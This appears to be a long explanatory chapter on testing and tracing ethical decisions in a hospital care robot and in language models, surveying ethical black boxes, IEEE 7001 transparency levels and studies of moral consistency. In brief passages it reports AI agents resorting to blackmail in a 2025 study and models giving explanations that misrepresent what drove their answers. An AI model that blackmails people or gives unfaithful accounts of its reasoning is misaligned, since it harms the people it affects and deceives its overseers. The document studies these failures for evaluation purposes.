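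Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than producing it. In ethics, it's usually the slowest step. An automatic oracle would be faster but would make its own mistakes. If it wrongly passes some failures, three million passes are no longer good evidence of a failure rate below one in a million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their argument and say that cheap simulation has made very extensive testing feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the oracle can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

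### When 300 cases are really 30

The figure of 299 assumes independent cases, but moral test cases rarely are independent. A team might write 30 stories about refusals and produce ten versions of each by changing names and wording. If the robot handles all versions of a story alike, 300 passes provide no more information than 30, which is only enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10. Repeated requests to the same patient are also related, as are cases written by one author, who may think only of patients like the ones she knows.

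Running one case many times doesn't solve the problem. Libert and colleagues ran each version of their undecided dilemmas 100 times, and for several models the answers varied between paraphrases about ten times more than the error bars from a single version implied. Likewise, if five nurses judge the same 20 refusals, the study has 100 judgements but still only 20 cases.

Representative cases are also hard to get. Hospital records describe refusals to human staff, and patients may refuse a robot for other reasons or more bluntly. The records may also omit whatever the staff thought unimportant. And the robot affects the cases it will face, because a patient it has bothered all morning may refuse everything in the afternoon. A supervised trial on the ward would give better evidence than old records.

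An overall failure rate can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose 1% of refusals come from patients who have become confused, and the robot handles one in ten of these patients badly. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample of 299 refusals would include about three confused patients, and the robot would probably treat all three well. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for this group, the hospital needs 299 cases from the group.

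Failures also differ in severity. Asking again ten minutes too early is a nuisance, while accepting a refusal that leads to a heart attack can be fatal. With a weighted total, a robot could offset a few very bad acts by being punctual. MoReBench's scoring has the same weakness. A separate limit for each level of severity would be safer. The hospital might accept premature requests in 1 case in 100, a limit it can check in a couple of working days. To show that dangerous acceptances occur in no more than 1 case in 10,000, it would need to test nearly 30,000 cases without finding one, so for the most severe failures it will probably have to rely on proofs and on physical limits to what the robot can do.

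## Tracing each decision to its reasons

Testing cannot rule out the rarest failures, so the hospital also needs a way to find out what went wrong after one happens. If a daughter complains that the robot asked her mother three times in ten minutes to take a pill, the staff will need a development trace to find out where the robot's rule came from. This trace links somebody's value to a requirement, a rule, a piece of code and a test. The staff will also need a decision trace to find out why the robot applied the rule at that bedside. It runs from the robot's inputs, through the rules that fired and the options it rejected, to the action it took.

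### From a value to a test, and back

A development trace can be a simple table that the designers keep up to date. Three rows for the care robot might look like this:

| Value | Requirement | Rule | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Do not wear down a patient who keeps refusing | After three refusals in an hour, call a nurse | Refusal counter | Second, third and fourth refusals |
| Privacy | Tell relatives only with consent, or in an emergency if the patient cannot answer | Tell the daughter if `consented or (emergency and unableToAnswer)` | Message sender | All eight combinations |
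| Welfare | Do not let a dangerous refusal pass | If risk is high, ask again now | Action selector | Severe illness with a bad mental condition |

The aviation guidelines DO-178C call for links in both directions between each requirement and its code and tests. Developers can follow the links forward to find requirements that were never implemented, and backward to find code that no requirement calls for.

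The care robot's original six rules fail the forward check. None of their factors represents autonomy, so the autonomy row in a table for those rules would be empty after the first cell. A check in the other direction would fail if a reviewer found a rule telling the robot to ask privately insured patients less often, because no requirement mentions insurance. A programmer may have added the rule on a hunch or copied it from another product, and the hospital should remove it unless somebody can justify it.

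An ethical decision model needs a link that aircraft software usually doesn't, from each requirement back to the value behind it and the people who hold that value. This link is the weakest because it depends on interpretation. ALMI's designers linked autonomy to the user's spoken assent, which seemed reasonable until someone considered an unconscious user. A complete table of links gives an ethicist something specific to dispute, though it doesn't show that the links are good. The table should cover numbers as well as rules, since a certainty factor can decide a case.

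### Flight recorders for robots

A robot's decision trace has to be recorded as the decision is made, because the inputs will have changed by the time anyone asks about them. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. Charisi and colleagues wanted the recorder to also store the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, but left open how often it should do so and how to protect people's privacy.

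Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings about every two seconds and camera images about every ten. One sample record, from a small wheeled robot turning left, contains the battery level, two wheel angles, eight infrared readings and a decision code with the reason "obstacle detected".

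The draft standard for an Ethical Black Box makes it optional to record the robot's decision and the reason for it. The required fields are mostly times, record sizes and checksums, so a recorder could meet the standard without recording why the robot acted. In the draft's sample log, the command "Run" has the same time stamp as an earlier "Halt", although its place in the sequence puts it about 11 seconds later. This small mistake would matter in a real log. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes the draft as incomplete and mentions working recorders for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

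When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest records. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. This is usually enough for a crash, which people notice at once. But a daughter may not hear about her mother's bad afternoon until the weekend, and by then the recorder may have overwritten it. The hospital could copy the robot's decisions about refusals to permanent storage, since there are only a few a day and they take up much less space than video.

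Bremner and colleagues built a recorder into the robot that follows Asimov's laws. At each update, about once a second, it logs the robot's beliefs, the rule it executed, the options with their scores, and the results of the comparisons between them. In one experiment, the robot's own goal was to walk to a dangerous object. The human was standing still and had given no order, so the first two laws did not favour either option. The robot therefore chose by the third law, self-protection, and walked to a safe object instead.

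This robot compares its options one law at a time, so a reader of the log can identify which law determined its choice. An earlier version combined all the scores into a single number. Bremner and colleagues abandoned that approach partly because it made the decisions harder for people to understand.

### One decision by the care robot

Borrowing from both designs, here is an invented record of the robot's decision to make its third request. It uses the experts' revised rules and a patient whose illness is on the border between low and medium severity:

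| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:10 |
| Robot | Ward 3 robot, rule base version 2 |
| Person responsible | Ward manager, with phone number |
| Event | Patient refuses her 14:00 pill for the second time |
| Words heard | "Not now" |
| Severity of illness | Low 0.55, medium 0.45 (bedside monitor, 14:05) |
| Mental condition | Bad 1.00 (nurse's entry, 08:00) |
| Long-term consequences | Low 1.00 (drug database) |
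| Rule for low risk | 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 |
| Rule for high risk | 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 |
| Options rejected | Accept the refusal: 0.44 × 0.70 = 0.308. Ask again later: 0 |
| Option chosen | Ask again now: 0.405 × 0.95 ≈ 0.385 |
| Limit checked | Two refusals this hour, so the robot may ask again |
| Action taken | Repeated the request at 14:06:14 |
| Origin of rules | Links to the development trace |

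An investigator would first listen to the audio, in case the patient had said something else. The next step is to change one entry at a time and recalculate:

| Change to the record | Accept the refusal | Ask again later | Ask again now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.308 | 0 | **0.385** |
| Severity fully low | **0.560** | 0 | 0 |
| Mental condition average | **0.308** | 0.252 | 0 |
| All certainty factors set to 1 | **0.550** | 0 | 0.450 |
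| Long-term consequences high | 0 | 0.352 | **0.385** |

The robot followed its rules, so the program is not at fault. But the entry for mental condition was six hours old, and a patient who was confused at breakfast may be clear-headed by two o'clock. If a nurse confirms that her condition was only average, the robot would have accepted her refusal with up-to-date information, and the hospital needs to update that entry more often. If the entry and the severity reading were both still correct, the investigator turns to the certainty factors and can follow the link in the last row of the record to the experts who chose them.

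The log will not contain everything that matters. *Robot Accident Investigation* gives a fictional example in which an elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's log shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the sensors in her home, and that it had asked aloud for help. Its own sensors were also producing bad data. The log did not record the cause of the bad data, which investigators learned by interviewing the cleaner. She had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as her employer required, and this had almost certainly damaged the sensors.

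The investigators used why-because analysis, testing each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. They concluded that the robot had not caused the fall but had failed at one of its main jobs. Their first recommendation was a backup communication system. They also wanted the robot to tell an engineer when it lost its connection, since Rose had probably not understood its requests.

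### Different records for different audiences

Rose, the investigators and the robot's manufacturer all need to understand the robot, but they need different information. IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, therefore has separate requirements for five audiences. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, and IEEE, an engineering association, published the final version in 2022 as the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* by Winfield, Watson and colleagues. The draft has a scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. These are its levels for robots, in shortened form, for two of the audiences:

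| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual | A device that records and replays the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
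| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualizing the log |

The other audiences are the general public, safety certifiers, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The public should at least be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer verified and validated the machine, which at higher levels may include the source code and the origin of any training data. Lawyers may need an ethical risk assessment and a complete audit trail. A development trace would help both certifiers and lawyers.

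Compliance alone means very little. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot with a user manual and no log would comply. Winfield, Booth and colleagues accept that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and want manufacturers to report a level for each audience.

In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, they choose level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The care robot should probably meet level 4 because, although its behaviours are also simple, people will argue about its reasons for choosing between them.

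Explanations for users have drawbacks as well. A robot that looked up its own log to answer "why did you just do that?" would break the rule that data flows only one way. Explanations can also reveal private information, and Winfield, Booth and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

### Did the stated reason make a difference?

Suppose the robot tells the daughter that it asked again because a missed dose could have serious long-term consequences. This explanation would be false, though she might find it reassuring. The record lists those consequences as low, and the recalculation shows that the robot would have asked again immediately even if they had been high.

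The same test works for any system that gives reasons. The tester alters or deletes the factor the system cites and checks whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, that factor probably didn't decide the case.

A factor can support a decision even if changing it alone makes no difference, because the other factors may be enough to produce the same decision. For example, the robot rates the risk as high when a patient is severely ill and in a bad mental condition. It would still do so if her illness were only of medium severity, or if her mental condition were average, but if both were true it would rate the risk as medium. Rose's accident was similar. She had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped because it also relied on the failed hub. The investigators were still right to recommend that the robot remind her to wear it, because the hub may be working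 next time. Testers should therefore change the cited factors together as well as separately.

Language models need more care. Suppose a model recommends accepting a patient's refusal because her last dose made her vomit. If the tester deletes the vomiting, the model may supply another good reason for the refusal, so it is better to replace the vomiting with a weak reason, such as that she is watching television. The model may also give different answers to the same question, so each version needs many runs. If the model accepts the refusal in 80 of 100 runs of the original, the rate in 100 runs of the changed version must differ by about 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Changing a detail that the model did not cite provides a useful comparison.

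The care robot's log comes from the same calculation that produced its action. A language model writes its reasons as text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the computation behind its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it often doesn't. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent what caused a model's answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in models trained to reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their written reasoning may be more or less accurate.

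Libert and colleagues provide more recent evidence, although they measured verdicts, not explanations. They tested nine leading models as agents in three moral dilemmas and found that rewording a scenario, without changing any morally relevant fact, could shift how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. A model that explained such a choice by citing the facts of the case would leave out the wording, which had made nearly all the difference. They also cite a 2025 study of AI agents that could resort to blackmail. Calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected whether it did so more than removing the explicit conflict between its goals did.

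### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues instead compared the kind of argument a model gives with the kind of action it chooses. They gave 13 language models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. They asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses.

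Another language model then assigned each response to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At Stage 1 people want to avoid punishment, at Stage 4 they follow the rules of their society, and at Stages 5 and 6 they appeal to abstract principles. Kasat and colleagues reported that 86% of the models' responses were at Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people. Only 10% were at Stage 4, where about half of human reasoning falls. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas, and asking for different styles of answer had no statistically significant effect.

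For most models, arguments and actions broadly matched. The association between them was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models consistently gave Stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling". The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. They suggest the cause is "moral ventriloquism", where training teaches models to talk like mature moral reasoners without teaching them to reason that way.

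It is hard to know how much of the decoupling is real, because an action does not itself have a stage. In one of the study's charts, breaking a rule counts as the principled choice. But in the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth, nearly all the responses followed the rule, and there are strong principled arguments for honesty. A model that chose honesty and gave such an argument could look inconsistent on that measure even though its argument supported its choice.

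The reported results also conflict. The main results put 10% of responses at Stage 4, but an appendix chart shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of the total. Kasat and colleagues report near-perfect consistency across dilemmas for every model, but a caption describes one model's consistency as notably low.

This sort of consistency is not necessarily a fault either, since a thoughtful person might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues describe the models as giving identical outputs to different problems, but only the stage stayed the same. The actions changed a great deal, with nearly all responses breaking the rule in some dilemmas and following it in others.

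Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the language developers train models to produce, so the high scores may partly reflect that overlap. The scoring models had similar training, and no human raters checked the scores. The study gives good reason not to treat impressive moral language as evidence of good moral judgement. It is weaker evidence about what caused the models' choices, because it did not remove or alter the stated reasons.

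### Judging the argument on its merits

Some people would say that the cause of a model's verdict doesn't matter. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it later, and the proof is just as valid even though it played no part in the guess. Likewise, if a model gives a sound argument for accepting a patient's refusal, the argument is sound whatever produced the verdict. Libert and colleagues mention related work of their own that assesses a model's moral competence by whether its justification holds up under critical scrutiny.

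It is reasonable to judge an adviser's advice by the argument given for it. A nurse who asks a model about a difficult refusal can read its argument, check the facts and reject the advice if the argument is bad. She doesn't need to know how the model arrived at the advice, and she may not know how she formed her own first impression either.

Accepting an argument that did not influence the decision is a poor standard for a robot that acts alone. The hospital needs to predict what the robot will do with the next patient, and such an argument is little help with that. It also doesn't help anyone fix the robot. If the robot kept asking because of an outdated entry, improving its explanation will not stop it from pestering someone else tomorrow.

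Real decoupling between a model's reasoning and its decisions would be a fault by either standard. If a model argues that a competent patient has the right to refuse medication and then recommends hiding the pill in her food, a nurse can tell something is wrong without knowing how the model works.

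## Testing language models, which have no rule base to inspect

A hospital could replace the care robot's rules with a language model that reads a description of each refusal and chooses a response. Nurses could still compare the model's choices with their own, because that comparison doesn't depend on how the system works inside. But engineers could no longer draw a Petri net of the rules, because a language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, none of which stands for a rule about patients. A structural check therefore has to look for faults in the pattern of the model's choices.

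Most faults in a rule base have a rough counterpart in that pattern:

| Fault | In a rule base | In a model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | No rule covers the patient | The model gives no answer, or a different one each time |
| Contradiction | Two rules require opposite responses to one patient | Rewording the case reverses the response |
| Loop | A conclusion depends on itself | The model treats A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A |

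Redundancy in a rule base has no obvious counterpart in tests of a language model, because an answer doesn't show whether the model could have reached it another way. Testing also gives weaker evidence than inspection. Engineers can read all twelve of the care robot's normalized rules, but they can only sample a language model's choices, so they may find faults but can't show that there are none.

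### Moral performance and moral competence

Agreement with the nurses also means less when the system is a language model. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. One model might accept a refusal because the patient is competent and understands the risk. Another might accept it because the description resembles a textbook case with that answer. The nurses would give both models the same score unless the test included a case that resembled the textbook one but differed in a morally relevant way.

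Imitation is one obstacle to telling the two apart, because the models were trained on most published moral tests and the commentary on them. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a university where one of the co-authors teaches, the team therefore wants new cases that no model has been trained on, such as an artificial-insemination case with very tangled family relationships. The team also wants testers to ask each question in several formats, because models in one study gave opposite answers to identical questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of picking from a list.

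Imitation is harder to detect when humans read the output, because people tend to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this tendency in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

Testing is also difficult because many considerations interact, and the context determines which ones count. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test therefore varies both relevant and irrelevant details, as metamorphic testing does.

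The last obstacle is that moral values differ between cultures and areas of life, while companies sell the same model all over the world. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures, and don't expect a cleverer test to solve the problem. A hospital can narrow the problem by choosing a referent for one ward, though patients there may still disagree about how much persuasion is acceptable.

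Existing tests mostly avoid these difficulties. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticizes evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgements. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests harder cases as well. Zhu and Lazar report that judges rated the models at least as highly as people under favourable conditions, but Libert and colleagues report that the models failed to identify what mattered when irrelevant details surrounded it.

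The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter that he does not believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. This is also a judgement, since he says nobody yet has a test for moral expertise. Without a test, moral expertise is as hard to rule out as to establish.

### Does a model rank some wrongs above others?

Researchers can't observe competence directly, but they can test some of its requirements. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) test one in *Do large language models rank moral values?* A decision-maker who weighs wrongs against each other should be able to order them from worst to least bad, so its choices should be transitive: if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C.

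One illustration is a military system with three possible targets. Attacking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking the second would destroy an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. If the system rates the first attack worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, no ranking fits its judgments, even if it gives a good reason for each one.

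The experiment used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of the concerns behind people's moral judgements: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each set of test cases contained seven short descriptions of somebody violating a different principle, such as a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the model had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which situation was morally worse.

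The six sets ranged from severe to mild violations, based on earlier ratings by people. Wasson and colleagues showed each model every set twice, switching which situation came first. This made 12 sets per model and 60 across the five models.

The researchers read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token (unit of text) of its reply, instead of asking each question many times and counting the answers. A choice might come out as 0.8 to 0.2, with no sampling error.

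### What it takes to fit a ranking

If a model picks one wrong over another 80% of the time, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a ranking. Wasson and colleagues used three definitions:

- The weak utility model assumes a single ranking. For every pair, the language model must pick the higher-ranked wrong as worse with a probability of at least 0.5.
- The high certainty model is the same, except that the probability must be at least 0.9.
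- The general random utility model assumes a mixture of rankings, from which the language model draws one at random for each choice.

A mixture can explain choices that look irrational. Suppose five nurses rank three wrongs: hiding a pill in a patient's food, disclosing a refusal to her daughter without her consent, and not reporting a dangerous refusal.

| Nurses | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
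| Two | Hiding | Telling | Not reporting |
| One | Telling | Not reporting | Hiding |
| One | Not reporting | Hiding | Telling |
| One | Not reporting | Telling | Hiding |

Three of the five nurses consider hiding worse than telling, three consider telling worse than not reporting, and three consider not reporting worse than hiding. If a model answered each question as a randomly chosen nurse would, its most frequent answers would therefore form a cycle. No single ranking of the three wrongs would fit its answers, although each nurse is consistent and a mixture of the nurses' rankings would fit them perfectly.

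The mixture test is not simply more lenient, however. If a model always picks hiding over telling and always picks telling over not reporting, every ranking in its mixture must put hiding above not reporting. A model that picked hiding over not reporting only half the time would pass the weak test and fail the mixture test. In general, any three wrongs must satisfy:

`P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1`

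With seven wrongs, further conditions apply, so Wasson and colleagues had a computer list all 5,040 possible rankings and check whether any mixture of them could produce the model's probabilities.

### Sixty sets of choices

The table shows how many of its 12 sets each model passed under each definition:

| Model | Single ranking | Single ranking, followed decisively | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
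| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but it is still far more than chance would produce. Of the 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs, only 5,040 contain no cycle, so a model that chose at random in each pair would fit a single ranking about once in 416 sets.

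Many of the failures were also narrow. In 15 of the 24 sets that fitted no single ranking, the published results list a circle in only one of the 35 possible groups of three principles. The test makes no allowance for near ties, so a probability of 0.49 where 0.51 would have fitted can make a whole set fail. The 90% test is also strict, because it requires near certainty even when two wrongs are about equally bad.

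The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Testing five models on six sets gave 30 comparisons between the two orders. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking or the circles that prevented one. In eight of those 26, the choices fitted a single ranking in one order but not in the other. In two of the remaining four comparisons, the model produced the same circle both times. The other two, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same complete ranking in both orders.

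The figure of 26 counts small and large changes alike. In five of those comparisons, only one or two pairs of neighbouring principles changed places. In others, the ranking almost turned upside down, as it did for Grok's fourth set:

| Rank | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Running over a squirrel on purpose | Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman |
| 2 | Eating pizza off a dead body | Ignoring a curfew |
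| 3 | Telling a girlfriend to change her religion | Sponsoring a rival team's bake sale |
| 4 | Cheating at cards | Cheating at cards |
| 5 | Ignoring a curfew | Telling a girlfriend to change her religion |
| 6 | Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman | Running over a squirrel on purpose |
| Least bad | Sponsoring a rival team's bake sale | Eating pizza off a dead body |

A strong bias towards one position can even produce a perfect ranking. Suppose the squirrel comes first in all its pairs, the pizza comes first in all its remaining pairs, and so on down the list. A model that always answered "1" would pass all three tests, and reversing the order within each pair would exactly reverse its ranking. Passing in one order is therefore no evidence that a model's answers depend on what the options are.

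### How averaging can create an order

Researchers often average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of answers, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study. Gemini was one of the four, but none of its individual sets had fitted a mixture.

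An invented example with the three wrongs from the ward shows how this can happen:

| | Hiding over telling | Telling over not reporting | Hiding over not reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Circle |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Circle in the other direction |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Hiding, telling, not reporting |

Both sets fail the weak test and the mixture test, and their average passes both.

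Wasson and colleagues say that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok don't match the rankings from any of those models' individual sets. Their detailed results contradict this for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is the same as its fourth set's ranking in both orders.

Averaging can also reveal a real preference. If a model prefers one option but is also biased towards whichever comes first, averaging the results from both orders may cancel that bias. The published averages combine both orders with all six levels of severity, so it's unclear how much of the final ranking reflects real preferences and how much is a product of the averaging. The two ends of the ranking may also reflect severity alone, since people had rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation in every set. A hospital should look at individual cases before it relies on any average.

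The study has other limits. The models had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off, and models that can reason first sometimes reach different conclusions. Reasoning might make the ranking steadier, or it might only help the models argue better for whichever situation came first. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities, and newer models have since replaced the five they tested. The researchers also didn't check whether the models would classify the violations under the same principles as people do.

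### The same considerations, a different verdict

Research on other irrelevant changes has had mixed results. The most encouraging result comes from MORPH-1K, the set of 1,000 moral cases in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each case. They then added noise: a short story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat history.

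The lists were compared using a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. Each feature on one list was matched with the closest feature on the other, and the similarity scores were averaged. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored about the same as these unrelated lists or lower in several conditions, so the measure can detect large failures.

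The noise usually changed how many features a model listed. The researchers think it mostly affected how finely the models divided the same points, but they can't rule out that some of the changes were moral ones that their measure missed.

An average similarity score can stay high even when a model omits an important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a patient's refusal, each with a match of 0.86. A sad story is then added to the case, and it makes the model omit the fact that the patient is competent. If the closest remaining match for that feature scores 0.60, the average falls only to 0.834, which is still within the range that the study counts as stable. Comparing the score with those of unrelated cases is a lenient test. A stricter test would compare it with the similarity between two lists that a model wrote on different occasions for the same case without the sad story.

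The stories came from an earlier, much less encouraging study by Shaw and colleagues. According to Zhu and Lazar, it found that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, likewise describe models as brittle and inconsistent in moral decisions. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a driverless car's brakes fail.

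These findings may be compatible, because MORPH-1K measures which considerations a model lists, while Shaw and colleagues measured its judgements. A model might list both the patient's right to refuse and the danger of a missed dose before and after a sad story. If the story made it give more weight to the danger, its judgement could change from accepting the refusal to asking again, but MORPH-1K would not detect this because the list would be the same.

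The MORPH-1K researchers used high reasoning effort throughout, which may also have helped the models set the stories aside. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record both lists and verdicts from the same models on the same cases, with reasoning switched on and off. *Discerning What Matters* shares four of its five authors with MORPH-1K, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups.

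For a robot that acts alone, the verdict matters more than the list.

### Four requirements for an agent

Libert and colleagues tested verdicts directly, in the study where rewording a scenario shifted a model's choices by up to 99 percentage points. They combined it with their tests of rising stakes and of options that everyone concerned wants, and with a fourth requirement, that the model be decisive. They measure this from the proportion of runs, *p*, in which it takes a given action:

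`decisiveness = 1 − 4p(1 − p)`

The published score averages this over several levels of stakes. At a single level, a robot that accepts a refusal in 95 of 100 identical runs scores 0.81, and one that accepts it in 80 scores 0.36. A robot that always waits for a nurse scores 1, so a robot can score well without intervening.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four results, so a zero on any one gives a zero overall. The nine models averaged between 0.53 and 0.75 across three dilemmas, but a model's score on one dilemma poorly predicted its score on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a dilemma about a financial company's privacy policy. Three dilemmas are too few to rank the models, but that gap is a good reason not to rely on a test from one kind of work when using a model for another.

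The models did best at responding consistently to rising stakes. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9. GPT-5.4 showed the odd pattern that the sales dilemma was designed to detect. It recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer less often as the price rose, then more often again at the highest price.

Two models with opposite values could both score well. In the privacy dilemma, a customer asks the company's agent a question about her data, and the agent can either answer or just link to the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered and Kimi K2.6 gave only the link in 85–90% of runs, but both scored about 0.8.

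But Claude was too firm when the situation changed. It still insisted on giving the information after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. Libert and colleagues worry that training models to raise this score could encourage rigid rule-following, so they recommend using it to check models but not to reward them during training.

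### Looking for faults in the written principles

The privacy dilemma can also test the agent's instructions. They required the agent to be helpful but to link to the policy instead of providing the information, and they permitted disclosure but discouraged it unless it was necessary. Two models settled on opposite answers, and six of the nine chose each answer about half the time. Libert and colleagues made the dilemma ambiguous on purpose, but such disagreement could also reveal an ambiguity that instruction writers had overlooked.

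Developers have written principles for their general-purpose models too. Libert and colleagues describe one common standard, that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. An inspector can read such principles, unlike the trained model, but a solver like N-Check's can't process them until somebody translates them into logic.

Testers can instead write many cases in which two principles conflict, give them to several models, and reread the document that states the principles wherever the models' answers differ. Suppose a hospital's principles include "accept a competent patient's refusal" and "never let a patient come to serious harm". If some models accept a patient's refusal of heart medication and others keep asking her to take it, the hospital has probably found a contradiction. If the models give different answers about whether to keep a patient's secret that she has been skipping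 doses, and no principle mentions secrets, the hospital has found a gap. If the document was clear and one model failed to follow it, the document doesn't need changing.

Models may also disagree because of how a case is worded, so differences between models are meaningful only if they are larger than the differences between one model's answers to reworded versions of the same case.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement, because models that learned from similar text may all resolve a contradiction in the principles the same way, perhaps by always putting safety first. The contradiction would then stay hidden until somebody read the principles carefully or trained a model that resolved it differently. Disagreement can show people which passages most need review, but they still have to read the rest of the document.

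### How much consistency is reasonable to ask for?

Hardly anyone would defend a robot whose decision depends on which option it reads first. It is harder to decide whether its choices in different situations should be consistent with each other.

Libert and colleagues argue that language models should be consistent, whatever values the stakeholders hold. If a model has no stable policy, stakeholders can learn little from tests about what it will do later. Decision theorists have a related argument called the money pump. Somebody who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money.

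If the care robot's judgements were circular and it compared two responses, then compared the winner with a third, its final choice would depend on which two it compared first. In the study of the robot governed by Asimov's laws, a circular ranking left the program with no best task, so it chose none.

A ranking may reasonably change with the situation. "Authority" covers both spraying graffiti on a courthouse and refusing to stand for a judge, and the two need not have the same place in a ranking of wrongs. Wasson and colleagues accept this and leave it to experts to decide whether the changes in ranking between the severe and mild sets were appropriate. Their transitivity tests compare only choices within the same set.

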